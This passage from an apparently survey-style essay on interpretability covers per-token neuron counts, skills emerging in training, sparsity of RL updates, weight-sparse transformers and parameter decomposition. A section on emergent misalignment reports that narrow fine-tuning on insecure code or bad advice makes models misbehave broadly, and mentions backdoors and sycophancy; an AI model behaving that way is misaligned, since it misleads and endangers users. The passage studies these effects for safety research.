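Unused neurons can also lower the share. *Neurons in Large Language Models* (2024) examined the OPT models, which range from 125 million to 66 billion weights. In some layers of the largest model, more than 70% of the neurons never activated on a large and varied collection of text. If a layer needs 500 of its 1,000 neurons and gains 1,000 that never activate, the share falls from 50% to 25% although the layer works as before. A falling share is therefore weak evidence that a larger model's computation is more concentrated. Unused neurons can't explain why the number of neurons needed rises.

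### Few neurons per token and few per behaviour

The measurement allows a different set of neurons at every token, so a small share of neurons per token does not show that each behaviour depends on few neurons.

Suppose a model has 10,000 neurons and needs 1,000 of them at each token. If they are always the same 1,000, it never needs the other 9,000. If they are instead a random 1,000 for each token, the model needs about 65% of its neurons for ten tokens and more than 99% for 50. In both cases it needs 10% of its neurons per token, but in the second it needs almost all of them for a short paragraph.

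Real models are somewhere in between. Szatkowski and colleagues cite earlier findings that the set of active neurons stays fairly stable while a model generates text after processing the prompt. The keystone neurons that Ji and colleagues found are active on very different prompts. But the active set can still change completely from one text to the next, and if a model needed only the same few neurons for everything, a much smaller model could replace it.

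Szatkowski and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B needs about 221,000 neurons, or 48.1% of its total, at each token. Arora and colleagues needed only about 200 (0.04%) for subject-verb agreement in the same model, using one sentence template. But they looked only at which of two verb forms came next, and they kept the other neurons at their average activations. The 221,000 neurons had to support the whole prediction, including which verbs suit the topic, with all other neurons set to zero.

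A model can need very many neurons at a token even when one behaviour at that token depends on only a few of them. Conversely, solving a long maths problem might take a modest number of neurons at each step but involve most of the network by the end. Shone and Dunlap found that even a single fact can involve many neurons.

The toy-model argument concerns the set of neurons that a behaviour needs across all its inputs and at every step. Finding that set requires a test that keeps the chosen neurons fixed while the inputs change, as in the agreement experiment. A per-token measurement can't identify this set, however small a share of neurons each token needs.

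### The result depends on the text

A loss measured on ordinary text is an average over whatever that text contains. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026), a post critical of the Goodfire work, asks which documents and prompts the results came from. It argues that people want interpretability mainly to anticipate new and harmful behaviour, so results on familiar text are the least useful. It proposes testing gibberish, system prompts, attempts to get round a model's safety training, and prompts with patterns that the model has to learn on the spot.

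Szatkowski and colleagues found that the share of neurons a model needs varies considerably between benchmarks, which is some evidence that the choice of text matters. LLaDA-8B, a model that refines a whole passage repeatedly instead of writing one token at a time, needed about 17% of its neurons on a test of everyday physical reasoning and 49% on a test of working out what a pronoun refers to. Some of this spread is probably noise, because a 1% change in accuracy is hard to measure on a single benchmark. The average share was much steadier across tasks in the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B, so Goodfire's figure may be less sensitive to the choice of text than a figure from a dense model would be.

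An average can also hide serious damage at a few tokens. With a starting loss of 2.0, a 2.9% rise adds an average of 0.058 per token. That rise could come from slightly worse predictions at every token, or from the right answer becoming 18 times less likely at 2% of tokens while the rest stay the same. If the model carries out steps of reasoning at those few tokens, it could fail at reasoning with almost no change in its average loss.

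Removing weak activations from a model may damage abilities that its loss on ordinary text doesn't reflect. Tigges and colleagues call the effect on capabilities modest, but their report has a section on restoring the model's reasoning afterwards, so reasoning presumably suffered more than the loss suggests. When Szatkowski and colleagues removed weak activations from a reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, its answers on a knowledge test tended to get longer, and its score dropped sharply because many ran past the length limit. On school maths problems, however, the same model held up slightly better than the ordinary version. A low loss on ordinary text is a reasonable sign that a model can still predict such text, but researchers need to check other abilities separately.

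### Extrapolating from a small model

Gemma 3 270M needs about 14,000 neurons per token (37.9% of its neurons), while Gemma 3 27B needs 286,000. Predicting the larger model's result from the smaller one's is much more accurate if we assume that the share stays constant rather than the number. A constant share predicts about 505,000 neurons, which is 1.8 times too high, whereas a constant number gives a prediction about 20 times too low.

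A better guess would use the trend. In Gemma 3, the number of neurons needed for each token grew by a factor of about 1.8 each time the total number of neurons doubled, assuming steady growth between the smallest and largest models. The rate differs between families, and a prediction from two neighbouring sizes could be far off, because the number needed fluctuates with size in some families, such as Qwen2.5.

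If the same trend held for a network of 1,000 neurons, the network would use about two thirds of them on every token. That size is far outside the range measured here, and most toy models don't predict ordinary text. But the extrapolation suggests that small networks could be misleading guides to large ones. If most neurons are used on every input, each has to be compatible with many computations at once, whereas a neuron in a large model may be needed on only a few kinds of text.

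Two things could explain why larger models need more neurons for each token. A larger model may do more at each token, such as drawing finer distinctions or keeping track of more of the context. The extra neurons would then serve behaviours that the small model lacks, and each mechanism could stay the same size. Alternatively, the larger model may spread each job over more neurons. Each mechanism would then be larger, and a toy version would leave more of it out.

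Per-token counts can't separate these explanations, because they combine everything the model is doing. Researchers would have to count the components behind a single behaviour in models of several sizes. The circuits that Makou and colleagues found for continuing a repeated sequence are a partial example. These circuits had more connections in larger models, but some connections were substitutes for one another, so the essential mechanism probably grew less than the number of connections did.

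## Evidence from training and fine-tuning

Most of the experiments so far examined the components of a fully trained model. Researchers can also watch components form while a model trains, or compare a model before and after fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples. If a behaviour appears when a few components change, those components may produce it, or they may only have changed what the rest of the network does.

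### Skills that appear suddenly

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) followed individual skills through the training of the Pythia models. They used five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, and ten models of each size that started from different random weights. Each model had 154 checkpoints, which are copies saved between the start of training and step 143,000.

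Each test was a single prompt. One contained a string of digits followed by the same string without its last digit, which the model had to predict. Others tested whether the model could continue a numbered list or complete the "Mary and John" sentence. The researchers counted a skill as present from the first checkpoint whose top prediction was right. The probability of the right token usually stayed very low, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next.

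To find out what had changed, they ran the post-jump checkpoint on the prompt and saved one head's attention pattern, which is how much it attended to each position. They then made the same head in the pre-jump checkpoint use that pattern. The earlier checkpoint kept its own weights, including those that determine what the head copies. After trying every head separately, they patched the 16 with the largest effects all at once, which closed most of the gap between the two checkpoints.

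The earlier model could therefore use the right attention patterns before it could produce them, which is sufficiency in the weaker sense. It already had most of what the skill needed, and the missing step was learning to attend to the right positions.

The researchers chose to patch 16 heads, and patching fewer had a weaker effect. Sixteen heads are 4% of the 384 in Pythia-410M but a third of the 48 in Pythia-70M. The choice of heads also depends on the prompt. For two prompts testing the same copying skill in Pythia-410M, the lists of 16 shared six heads on average, compared with one or two by chance. In one model they shared only two.

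The random starting weights affected whether and when a skill appeared. At the two largest sizes, all ten models learned to copy the digits, but some smaller models never did. At about the size of GPT-2 small, most models had not learned the indirect-object task by the end of training. The best-known circuit in the field may therefore perform a task that GPT-2 small would not have learned from different starting weights. A toy network may also fail to learn a task because of its starting weights, so researchers need to train several networks with different ones.

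Baherwani and colleagues then trained small transformers on tasks where they knew the right attention pattern. In one task, the model reads 16 random bits and writes 16 more. Each output bit records whether the number of 1s among three particular input bits is odd. A one-layer model learned the output bits in sudden steps, in an order that varied with the starting weights. At one step, two heads that had attended to all the bits about equally both switched to the right ones. When the researchers biased the heads towards the right bits from the start, the model learned the whole task quickly and smoothly.

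Long inputs made the patterns much harder to find. In a second task, each cell in a row depends on three neighbouring cells in the previous row. With rows of 512 cells, the model made no progress in 10,000 steps, but it learned the task almost at once when the researchers biased its attention. A toy model with short inputs can therefore easily learn a task that a model with long inputs learns late or not at all.

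### Skills as discrete units

These sudden jumps fit the quantization model, a theory that Eric Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023. According to this theory, a language model learns many discrete skills, or quanta, starting with the most common, and it learns each one abruptly. The overall loss still falls smoothly because it averages over so many skills.

Suppose the share of tokens that require the k-th most common skill is proportional to 1/k². A model that has learned the n most common skills still fails on the rest, whose combined share is roughly proportional to 1/n. Going from 10 skills to 100 reduces these failures about tenfold. The model learns each skill in one jump, but most of the jumps are too small to see in the total failure rate, which follows a smooth power law.

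Skills can arrive at different times during training and still share components. *An exactly solvable model for emergence and scaling laws* (2024) offers a possible explanation. Training improves common skills much faster than rare ones, so only one skill is changing much at any moment. The skills then develop as if they were independent, even though nothing in the network separates them. Researchers could study a skill by training a small network on it alone if every skill had its own components, but different arrival times don't show that this is the case.

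In *On the creation of narrow AI*, Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark (2025) directly tested whether skills occupy separable parts of a network. They trained small networks on two families of odd-or-even problems like the one above. Each family had three simple problems and a harder one that combined them. They then removed the neurons that mattered least to the first family's combined problem, hoping to keep that skill and lose the second family's.

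The two skills were often entangled. Even after the researchers had removed as many neurons as they could without losing the first skill, a short retraining could often restore part of the second. The retraining was too short to teach the second skill from scratch, so some of its mechanism must have survived. The amount of entanglement varied greatly with the random seed, and in some networks the skills separated cleanly. Extra training on the first skill, with a penalty that pushes all of a neuron's weights towards zero together, also removed the second skill permanently.

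Michaud and colleagues removed the neurons that seemed least important for predicting Python code from Llama-3.2-1B, which has about 131,000 MLP neurons, and then retrained the model on Python. Removing random neurons worked just as well after a moderate amount of retraining, so keeping the supposed Python neurons gave no lasting advantage. The model's Python ability may still have been somewhat concentrated in certain neurons beforehand, because retraining could have rebuilt what the random removal destroyed. The researchers also acknowledge that a better way of choosing neurons might have worked better.

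Another of their experiments is a problem for premise 3 of the toy-model argument, that a small network trained on a suitable task learns the same mechanism. Of 40 networks trained on four simple problems and the combination of all four, 27 learned the combination within 2 billion examples, but none of the 40 trained on the combination alone did. Learning the simple problems evidently gave the networks parts they needed for the combination. The researchers warn that the task is contrived, but the experiment shows that a suitable training task can be much broader than the behaviour one wants to study.

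### When a domain gets its own neurons

Michaud's team looked for Python-specific neurons in one model. In *Decodable but Not Detachable*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and Mukherjee (2026) looked for domain-specific neurons in three models, which have 939,008 MLP neurons in total. They measured each neuron's average activation on four domains, ignoring sign, and calculated each domain's share of the total. A neuron equally active on all four has a 25% share for each, and they set the threshold for a selective neuron at 60%.

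No neurons passed when the domains were four groups of academic subjects, such as biomedicine and the humanities, but about 1% passed when the domains were English, Spanish, Chinese and computer code. The researchers then zeroed the 2% of neurons most associated with each domain and measured how much more the loss rose than when they zeroed random neurons.

| Model | Selective for a language or code | Rise in loss, same domain | Rise in loss, other domains |
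|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1.14% (about 2,900) | 1.82 | −0.01 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65% (about 1,500) | 2.19 | −0.06 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.84% (about 3,900) | 3.37 | 0.01 |

A rise of 1.82 multiplies perplexity by about six, so these neurons matter a great deal to their own domain and hardly at all to the others. This is some of the best evidence for specialised neurons in language models, though there are thousands of these neurons.

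The test for academic subjects can miss neurons that respond strongly to a subject's technical terms, because it averages over all tokens and most words in a question are ordinary English. For example, a neuron might have an activation of 5 on the 2% of tokens in biology questions that are technical terms, and 0.1 everywhere else. Its average would be about 0.2 on biology and 0.1 on each of the other three subjects, so biology's share would be only 40% and the neuron would fail the test. Zeroing the neurons most associated with a subject also did up to 2.4 times as much damage to that subject as to the others, on average. Subjects therefore seem to have some neurons of their own, though these are far less distinct than the neurons for languages.

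Even the neurons for code aren't specialised for code alone. Zeroing them lowered scores on school maths problems written in English by 16 to 24 percentage points more than zeroing random neurons did. The maths scores were noisy (zeroing random neurons raised Qwen's from 30.7% to 36.0%), but the effect appeared in all three models.

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that a domain gets its own neurons when its training text uses different tokens from the rest. Chinese and English share few tokens, so training on one leaves many of the other's neurons unchanged, whereas biology and physics questions share most of their vocabulary. This explanation is plausible, but the researchers compared finished models and didn't vary the training data. If they are right, a small network trained only on Chinese could resemble a partly separate portion of a large model, but one trained only on biology questions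 probably would not.

### Reinforcement learning and rounding

Fine-tuning seems to offer an easier way to find a behaviour's components, by comparing the weights before and after. In reinforcement learning, a model produces answers and training makes the better ones more likely. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared published models before and after this kind of training, in which it included training on fixed pairs of better and worse answers. Only 4% to 31.5% of the weights had changed, while fine-tuning on written examples typically changed 85% to 94%.

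Training changes a small share of a model's weights, but that is still a very large number of weights. In one model family, it changed 18.6% of the 8B model's weights (about 1.5 billion) and 4.8% of the 70B model's (about 3.4 billion). Unlike a circuit, the changes were spread fairly evenly over almost every matrix in every layer.

In another experiment, the researchers retrained a model from the same starting point, updating only the weights that had changed the first time. The retrained model performed at least as well as the fully trained one, and 90.5% or 94.0% of their weights matched, depending on the training method. Much of that agreement was automatic, because most weights hadn't changed in either model. The performance is more informative because it shows that the other weights didn't need to be updated.

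Later work traced much of the effect to rounding. Models usually run in bfloat16, a number format with only two or three significant digits. In *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) found that in single training steps, about 99% of weights had a nonzero gradient, but about 99% were unchanged after rounding to bfloat16.

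A change has to exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to alter its rounded value, or about 0.00008 for a weight of 0.02. Reinforcement learning typically moves a weight by about 0.000003 per step, so reaching that threshold would take about 26 steps in the same direction. The training program stores a more precise copy in which small changes add up, but many weights never move far enough to change the rounded value. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) found that only 0.54% of weights in the precise copy stayed the same after an update.

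Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, agree that rounding makes the changes look sparse, and the sparsity largely disappeared when they raised the learning rate. They also criticised the earlier measurements for using a fixed tolerance, which does not suit large and small weights equally well. Using a better test, they found that reinforcement learning had changed between 8% and 64% of weights.

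But they think rounding is only part of the explanation. Five training runs from the same starting model, with different data and methods, changed many of the same weights. In the layer they examined, the weights changed by both runs in any pair made up 55% to 60% of those changed by either, compared with 37% to 47% by chance. They attribute this to the structure of the original model, which steers updates away from the directions that matter most to its existing computation.

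Some of this overlap could come from rounding too. The smallest weights need the smallest changes to cross a rounding boundary, so they should tend to show up as changed in every run. But the changed weights also formed stripes along particular rows and columns, which is harder to explain by rounding alone.

The changed weights account for everything new in a bfloat16 model, since the others are identical to before. But their number doesn't show how many weights the new behaviour requires. Zhu and colleagues cite work by Shenfeld and colleagues in which training at higher precision changed nearly all the weights and the model performed no better. How many weights change therefore depends heavily on the number format and the learning rate, which have little to do with the behaviour.

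### Emergent misalignment

A much smaller update can have broad effects. In emergent misalignment, fine-tuning a model on one narrow kind of harmful example makes it behave badly in unrelated situations. Betley and colleagues discovered this with insecure code, and Turner and colleagues later found it with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous advice about extreme sports.

They also produced it with low-rank adapters, which leave the original weights alone and add a simple matrix to some of them. The simplest, a rank-1 adapter, consists of two vectors, a and b, and a fixed scale s. If W is the original matrix and x its input, then

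new output = Wx + s (a · x) b

The adapter computes one number, a · x, from the input x and adds a fixed vector b scaled by that number. It works like one extra neuron with no nonlinear function.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) describes a version of this experiment with a single rank-1 adapter in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. Each down projection in this model turns 13,824 activations into 5,120 outputs, so a rank-1 adapter on one of them has 18,944 trained numbers, about 0.0001% of the model's total. The adapter can change all of the roughly 71 million weights in that matrix, but only in a single coordinated pattern. The reinforcement-learning updates left most weights unchanged, but the changes in each matrix had nearly the highest rank possible, so no small number of vectors could describe them. An update can therefore change few weights without being limited to few directions of change, or the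 reverse.

Haseeb and Tahir (2026), in *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, looked for the attention heads through which such updates act. They used larger adapters in the attention and MLP layers of Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, and trained one version of the model on each of the three kinds of bad advice. For each version, they calculated the average difference in the residual stream between misaligned and aligned answers. They then inserted each head's output from the fine-tuned model into the original model and measured how far this moved the residual stream in the direction of that difference.

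They took the five heads with the largest effects from 368 candidates. These five make up 0.9% of the model's 576 heads. While the fine-tuned model wrote its answers, they replaced those heads' outputs with those from the original model for the same text. The table gives the share of answers that another language model classified as misaligned but coherent.

| Fine-tuned on | Unaltered | Five heads reverted | Random heads reverted |
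|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Extreme sports | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

Reverting five heads removed about three quarters of the misaligned answers in two models, but less than half in the third, the medical model. Three of the five heads were the same in all three models. Such an overlap would almost never occur by chance. The three heads' outputs were also partly interchangeable between models. The test used only nine prompts, with 16 answers to each.

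The five heads may mostly pass on the effects of changes in other components, so this result does not show that they contain the misalignment. The replacement outputs come from a complete run of the original model, which means they also lack the effects of every change that fine-tuning made in earlier layers. The three models may also share these heads only because they all started from the same weights, and another base model could use different heads.

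### How small updates act through unchanged components

Suppose a pretrained model can write reckless characters in fiction. Thousands of its neurons and attention heads contribute, and they become active when the activation along some direction in the residual stream exceeds 2. On an ordinary question about savings, this value is 0. Fine-tuning adds one adapter that raises it to 3 on every question. The neurons and heads after the adapter keep the same weights, but their input has changed, so the model now gives reckless financial and medical advice, along with any other reckless output those components can produce.

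The adapter is a small update because it uses abilities the model already had. Removing it would restore the old behaviour, which makes the mechanism look tiny, but the same adapter would do nothing of interest in a network that had never learned to write reckless characters.

Several findings fit this picture. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations on particular questions before fine-tuning could predict how misaligned its answers to those questions would become. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions that neurons acquired in pretraining. They compared each neuron in fine-tuned models with its counterpart in the original. The fine-tuned models included some with emergent misalignment and some with backdoors, which are hidden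 behaviours that a trigger sets off.

The parts of a model that change most during fine-tuning may not be the parts that matter most to its performance. Li, Sen and colleagues tested this in *Decoupling Internal Representational Changes and Causal Importance in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2026). They fine-tuned four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama-2-7B, to classify sentiment, answer questions and translate, and measured how much each layer's attention patterns and representations had changed. They also ranked the connections between components by estimated effect and kept the top 400, which is 1% to 4% of those in GPT-2 small, depending on how one counts a head's inputs. These 400 connections preserved at least 90% of performance.

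The layers containing the most important components were generally not the ones that fine-tuning had changed most. A layer's attention can change a lot just because earlier changes in the model altered its input, and an important component may have needed no adjustment. Searching only where fine-tuning made the biggest difference is therefore likely to miss much of a behaviour's mechanism.

Researchers can also restrict training to chosen neurons. *A Few Bad Neurons* reports an attempt to reduce sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in Gemma 2 models. The method retrained only the 3% of MLP neurons that best predicted sycophantic behaviour (about 7,200 in the 2B model and 18,000 in the 9B model). On four benchmarks, it matched or beat the best existing methods. Retraining these neurons is therefore enough to change the behaviour, but the behaviour may not originate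 in them. The result should be compared with retraining a random 3%, which might also have worked, given how much a single rank-1 adapter can do.

Ordinary fine-tuning has no such restriction and can spread a change across many components. *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* (2024) examined direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected replies. Silencing toxic neurons explained only 31.8% of the reduction in toxicity, whereas an early explanation had held that models learn to avoid toxic language by switching those neurons off. Training also made other neurons push against toxic language, though it made many neurons push slightly towards it.

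The adapter and sycophancy experiments show how small an effective update can be, while the toxicity result shows what training changes when it can adjust all the weights. Neither measures the size of the whole mechanism behind the behaviour, which also includes components that didn't need to change. A toy model of emergent misalignment would need some version of those components before fine-tuning. This is one reason to make model organisms from pretrained language models, although it doesn't establish how closely they resemble models that become misaligned by accident.

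## Models built with few connections, and weights split into simple parts

A circuit with few neurons can still have too many connections to follow, as Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement. Two newer approaches aim for simpler mechanisms. One trains a language model with very few connections from the start. The other takes a trained model and rewrites its weights as a sum of simple parts, only a few of which should matter on any given input.

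### Training with most weights at zero

In November 2025, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI published sparse models in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*. They trained transformers similar to GPT-2 on Python code, and after every training step they kept the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They started with all the weights and gradually reduced the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero at the end.

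In an ordinary, or dense, model, each neuron reads from and writes to every coordinate of the residual stream, so training can spread one concept over hundreds of coordinates. According to OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a neuron in a sparse model has only a few dozen connections, which makes this spreading difficult.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens, and looked for the smallest circuit that could do each one. Each component was a single neuron, one channel of an attention head, or one coordinate that a layer reads or writes. They gave each component an on/off switch, then trained the switches to reduce both the errors on the task and the number of components left on. Components that were switched off were fixed at their average value over the training text (mean ablation).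 The usual target was a loss of 0.15, which means giving the right token a probability of about 86%.

Circuits in a sparse model had about 16 times fewer connections than circuits with the same task loss in a dense model that predicted Python equally well. A worse model might have simpler circuits just because it does less, so it matters that the two models were matched. The sparse models' circuits typically had several hundred to a few thousand connections, well under 1% of the models' 0.9 to 14.8 million nonzero weights.

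These circuits are sufficient under mean ablation, since the search required them to reach the target with everything else ablated. They are also necessary, because ablating them made performance on the tasks much worse.

### Closing a quotation mark

A Python string that opens with a double quotation mark must close with one, and the same goes for single marks. Gao and colleagues found a circuit for this with 12 components and nine connections, or at most about 0.001% of the nonzero weights in a model of the sizes above. It works as follows:

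1. The opening mark's token writes to the residual stream, using one coordinate for a single mark and another for a double mark.
2. Two neurons in the first MLP layer turn these into two new signals. One is positive for either kind of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it records the type.
3. At the end of the string, an attention head in layer 10 looks for the detector signal and therefore attends to the opening mark. It copies the type signal from there to the current position.
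4. If the copied signal is positive, it raises the logit of a closing double mark. If it is negative, it raises the logit of a single one.

The account treats the attention head's query as the same at every position. Gao and colleagues tested this by fixing the query at a constant value across all their text. This raised the loss by 0.000026, compared with 0.000147 when they removed the query, so the simplification is reasonable.

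The two neurons and two attention channels at the centre of this circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the circuit uses only nine of them. Some of these components may therefore have other functions too. The researchers chose this task and two others for detailed study because their circuits looked simple, so nine connections is not typical.

Researchers used another circuit to predict the model's mistakes. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages an "opening bracket" signal over all the text so far and checks whether the average is high enough. Suppose an opening bracket counts as 1 and every other token as 0. A nested list with two opening brackets in 20 tokens averages 0.1, and a flat list of the same length averages 0.05. But a nested list with two in 100 tokens averages only 0.02, so the model should mistake it for a flat one.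 An unmatched opening bracket in an earlier comment should raise the average and make the model mistake a flat list for a nested one.

The model made both mistakes, and it made the one on long lists even with nothing pruned. This is better evidence for the circuit than a high score, because the circuit predicted how the whole model would fail on new inputs. But the published diagram is simpler than the mechanism. To get it down to seven components and four connections, the researchers removed redundant components by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate. The parts they left out include 48 neurons and 11 attention channels.

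### What sparsity costs

Sparser models have smaller circuits but predict text less well. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model wider while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed, which gives each neuron fewer connections. They had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. Training on more text also tended to make the circuits larger, even though it improved the models' predictions.

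Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, both to train and to run. This is partly because modern chips multiply solid blocks of numbers very quickly, but scattered nonzero weights can't take advantage of this. Gao and colleagues expect that sparse models will never match dense ones in efficiency, and that nobody will train a frontier model this way.

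It is also unclear how many of the behaviours that matter for safety have such small circuits. Commenting on leogao's forum post *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Daniel Kokotajlo pointed out that the circuitry for a model's high-level goals presumably involves far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues also expect complex behaviours in more capable models to have extremely large circuits.

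### A circuit for a nonsense task

In *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Jacob Drori (2026) repeated the experiment with models trained on simple English stories and found smaller circuits in the sparse models on two of three tasks. On the third task, telling questions from statements, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model, and these were only modestly smaller.

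Drori then tested whether pruning could find a circuit for something the model doesn't do. The real task was to continue a phrase like "when Rita went home," with "she" or "he". In the nonsense version, the right answer was "when" after a female name and "is" after a male one. Pruning found a circuit for the nonsense task that had about 30 components and was more than 95% accurate. The real task needed about 10, so the difference in size is somewhat informative, but 30 is still very few for a behaviour that training never produced.

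Components could also change roles when Drori removed the rest of the model. One appeared to classify questions in the pruned model but did not do so in the original. In another circuit, a head that normally attends to the name attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because the signals the circuit kept were strong only at the name.

In a third test, Drori ran the pruned circuits on new inputs. Each prompt had two names, and the model had to choose the pronoun for the first. The prompts used for pruning had one male and one female name, so a circuit could succeed by using either the first name's gender or the opposite of the second name's. The original model must have done something like the first, because it gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% when both names had the same gender. But many of the 77 pruning runs that reached the target loss produced circuits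 that gave the right pronoun almost no probability on these same-gender prompts.

These results are a serious problem for the pruning method, but they apply less directly to the OpenAI circuits. Drori mostly set pruned components to zero, because this gave smaller circuits than setting them to their averages, but later suspected that averages would have been more faithful. Using averages would also have given around 100 components for the pronoun task. Gao and colleagues used averages, and confirmed some of their interpretations by patching and by predicting mistakes. The quotation and bracket circuits are therefore more credible than the 16-fold difference, which depends entirely on pruning. Drori notes that this flaw in the pruning doesn't count against sparse training itself.

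### What single weights do

In another follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) studied individual weights without pruning. They removed one weight at a time from the MLP layers and recorded which predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is `import` or `from`".

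They tested each rule by restoring the weight only where the rule applied, which had to recover at least 75% of the performance lost by removing the weight. Restoring it only where the rule did not apply had to recover at most 25%. The rule also had to cover no more than half of all tokens and hold up on ten new samples of text. The "import" rule recovered essentially all of the lost performance on the first test and none on the second.

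| Model | Nonzero weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M (dense) | 0.4% |

The two Drori models are the fairest comparison because they have the same design and training text. The share of weights with a reliable rule was over six times as large in the sparse model, which supports the claim that sparse training makes a network easier to read. Most nonzero weights still had no such rule, though some may follow rules that are hard to state in terms of a few neighbouring tokens. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

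### From sparse models to dense ones

The quotation circuit shows that a transformer can do the task with a handful of connections, and that training can find this solution. A dense model may use a different solution, because nothing in its training discourages mechanisms that need thousands of connections. The sparsity rule prevents a sparse model from learning many of these.

Gao and colleagues compared the losses of sparse and dense models on individual tokens. The correlation was 0.93, almost the same as the 0.94 between two dense models with different starting weights. Sparse and dense models therefore tend to predict the same tokens poorly, but this similarity in behaviour does not show that they work the same way internally.

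They also tried to connect sparse and dense models directly by training a sparse model alongside an existing four-layer dense model. Before each attention and MLP layer, they added a pair of translators, called bridges. One converts the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and the other does the reverse. Training required that a forward pass could start in one model, cross a bridge and finish in the other, and still match the dense model's predictions.

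The researchers then chose a component in the sparse model that recorded the type of quotation mark. On a string that opened with a double mark, they set this component to its value for a single mark, translated the change and added it to the dense model's activations. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single mark. A similar change made the dense model more likely to put a colon after `return True`, as if the line had said `while True`, but the effect was weaker.

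This shows that the dense model has a direction for quotation type that affects its answer, but not that it computes this direction with two neurons or reads it with one head. Training also pushed the sparse model to match the dense one, which accounts for some of the agreement. The bracket circuit offers a stricter test, because an ordinary model that also averages brackets should make the same mistakes on long lists.

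### Splitting a trained model's weights

Parameter decomposition starts with the dense model itself. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a version that they and others developed at Goodfire and published in May 2026. It writes each weight matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each one consists of two vectors, u and v, so for an input x,

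Wx = (v₁ · x) u₁ + (v₂ · x) u₂ + … + a small remainder

Each subcomponent works like a rank-1 adapter from the emergent misalignment experiments, reading from the direction v and writing the vector u. If an input is orthogonal to v₁, the first subcomponent contributes nothing and can be removed for that input. A matrix can be split into more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, so the method can separate mechanisms that overlap in superposition.

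There are endless ways to write a matrix as such a sum, and the method looks for one in which each input needs as few subcomponents as possible. A second network, trained together with the subcomponents, estimates how much each subcomponent matters at each token, from 0 (removable) to 1 (essential). The training penalises changes in the model's output when removable subcomponents are reduced, large numbers of essential subcomponents, and subcomponents that matter too often.

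Switching off every removable subcomponent at once would be too easy a test, because their effects can cancel out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 1 to the right answer's logit, another adds 2 and a third subtracts 2. Keeping only the first gives the same total as keeping all three, so the other two look irrelevant. But removing only the third raises the total from 1 to 3. The method therefore sets each removable subcomponent to its own level between fully off and fully on. It chooses some levels at random and others with an optimiser that searches for the most damaging combination. It would count both the second and third subcomponents as essential.

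Braun and colleagues applied the method to a four-layer model with 67 million weights that they had trained on varied text. They decomposed all 24 attention and MLP matrices and found about 10,000 subcomponents in use. On average, the model needed 205 of them (2.1%) at each token. Allowing the method up to four times as many subcomponents didn't increase the number in use, which is some evidence that the 10,000 reflect the model's structure and not just the method's settings.

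Keeping so few subcomponents makes the model noticeably worse. The last column below gives the point in training at which the original model had the same loss.

| Subcomponents left on | Loss | Perplexity | Same loss after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% of training |
| All | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Essential ones, others at random levels | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Only those with some importance | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |

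When the model uses only the roughly 205 subcomponents that matter at each token, it predicts text about as well as it did after an eighth of its training. Part of what it learned in the rest of training is therefore missing from the decomposition. The 205 is a count per token, like the neuron counts, and does not measure the size of any one behaviour's mechanism.

### Six subcomponents or 150

Braun and colleagues looked for the subcomponents the model needs to continue "The princess lost" with "her", a word it gives a probability of 0.586. Six subcomponents (0.06% of those in use) were enough when all the others were switched off, and the probability of "her" rose to 0.895. But when the set also had to withstand damaging combinations of the others, it needed 150 subcomponents (at most 1.5%).

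The roles of the six components make sense. Four carry the information that the princess is female from "princess" to "lost", and the other two respond to "lost" by making a pronoun more likely. The six also gave the right answer when the sentence began with "The lady". Removing just one of them from the full model changed its top prediction to "his". A circuit like this would probably do well on the usual tests of sufficiency and necessity.

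Yet when the optimiser chose the levels of all the other subcomponents, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. Braun and colleagues explain that the six subcomponents promote "her" but don't suppress the parts of the model that favour other words. Switching those parts off entirely hides the problem. The rise from 0.586 to 0.895 suggested a problem, because a faithful copy of the mechanism should not give "her" a higher probability than the model does.

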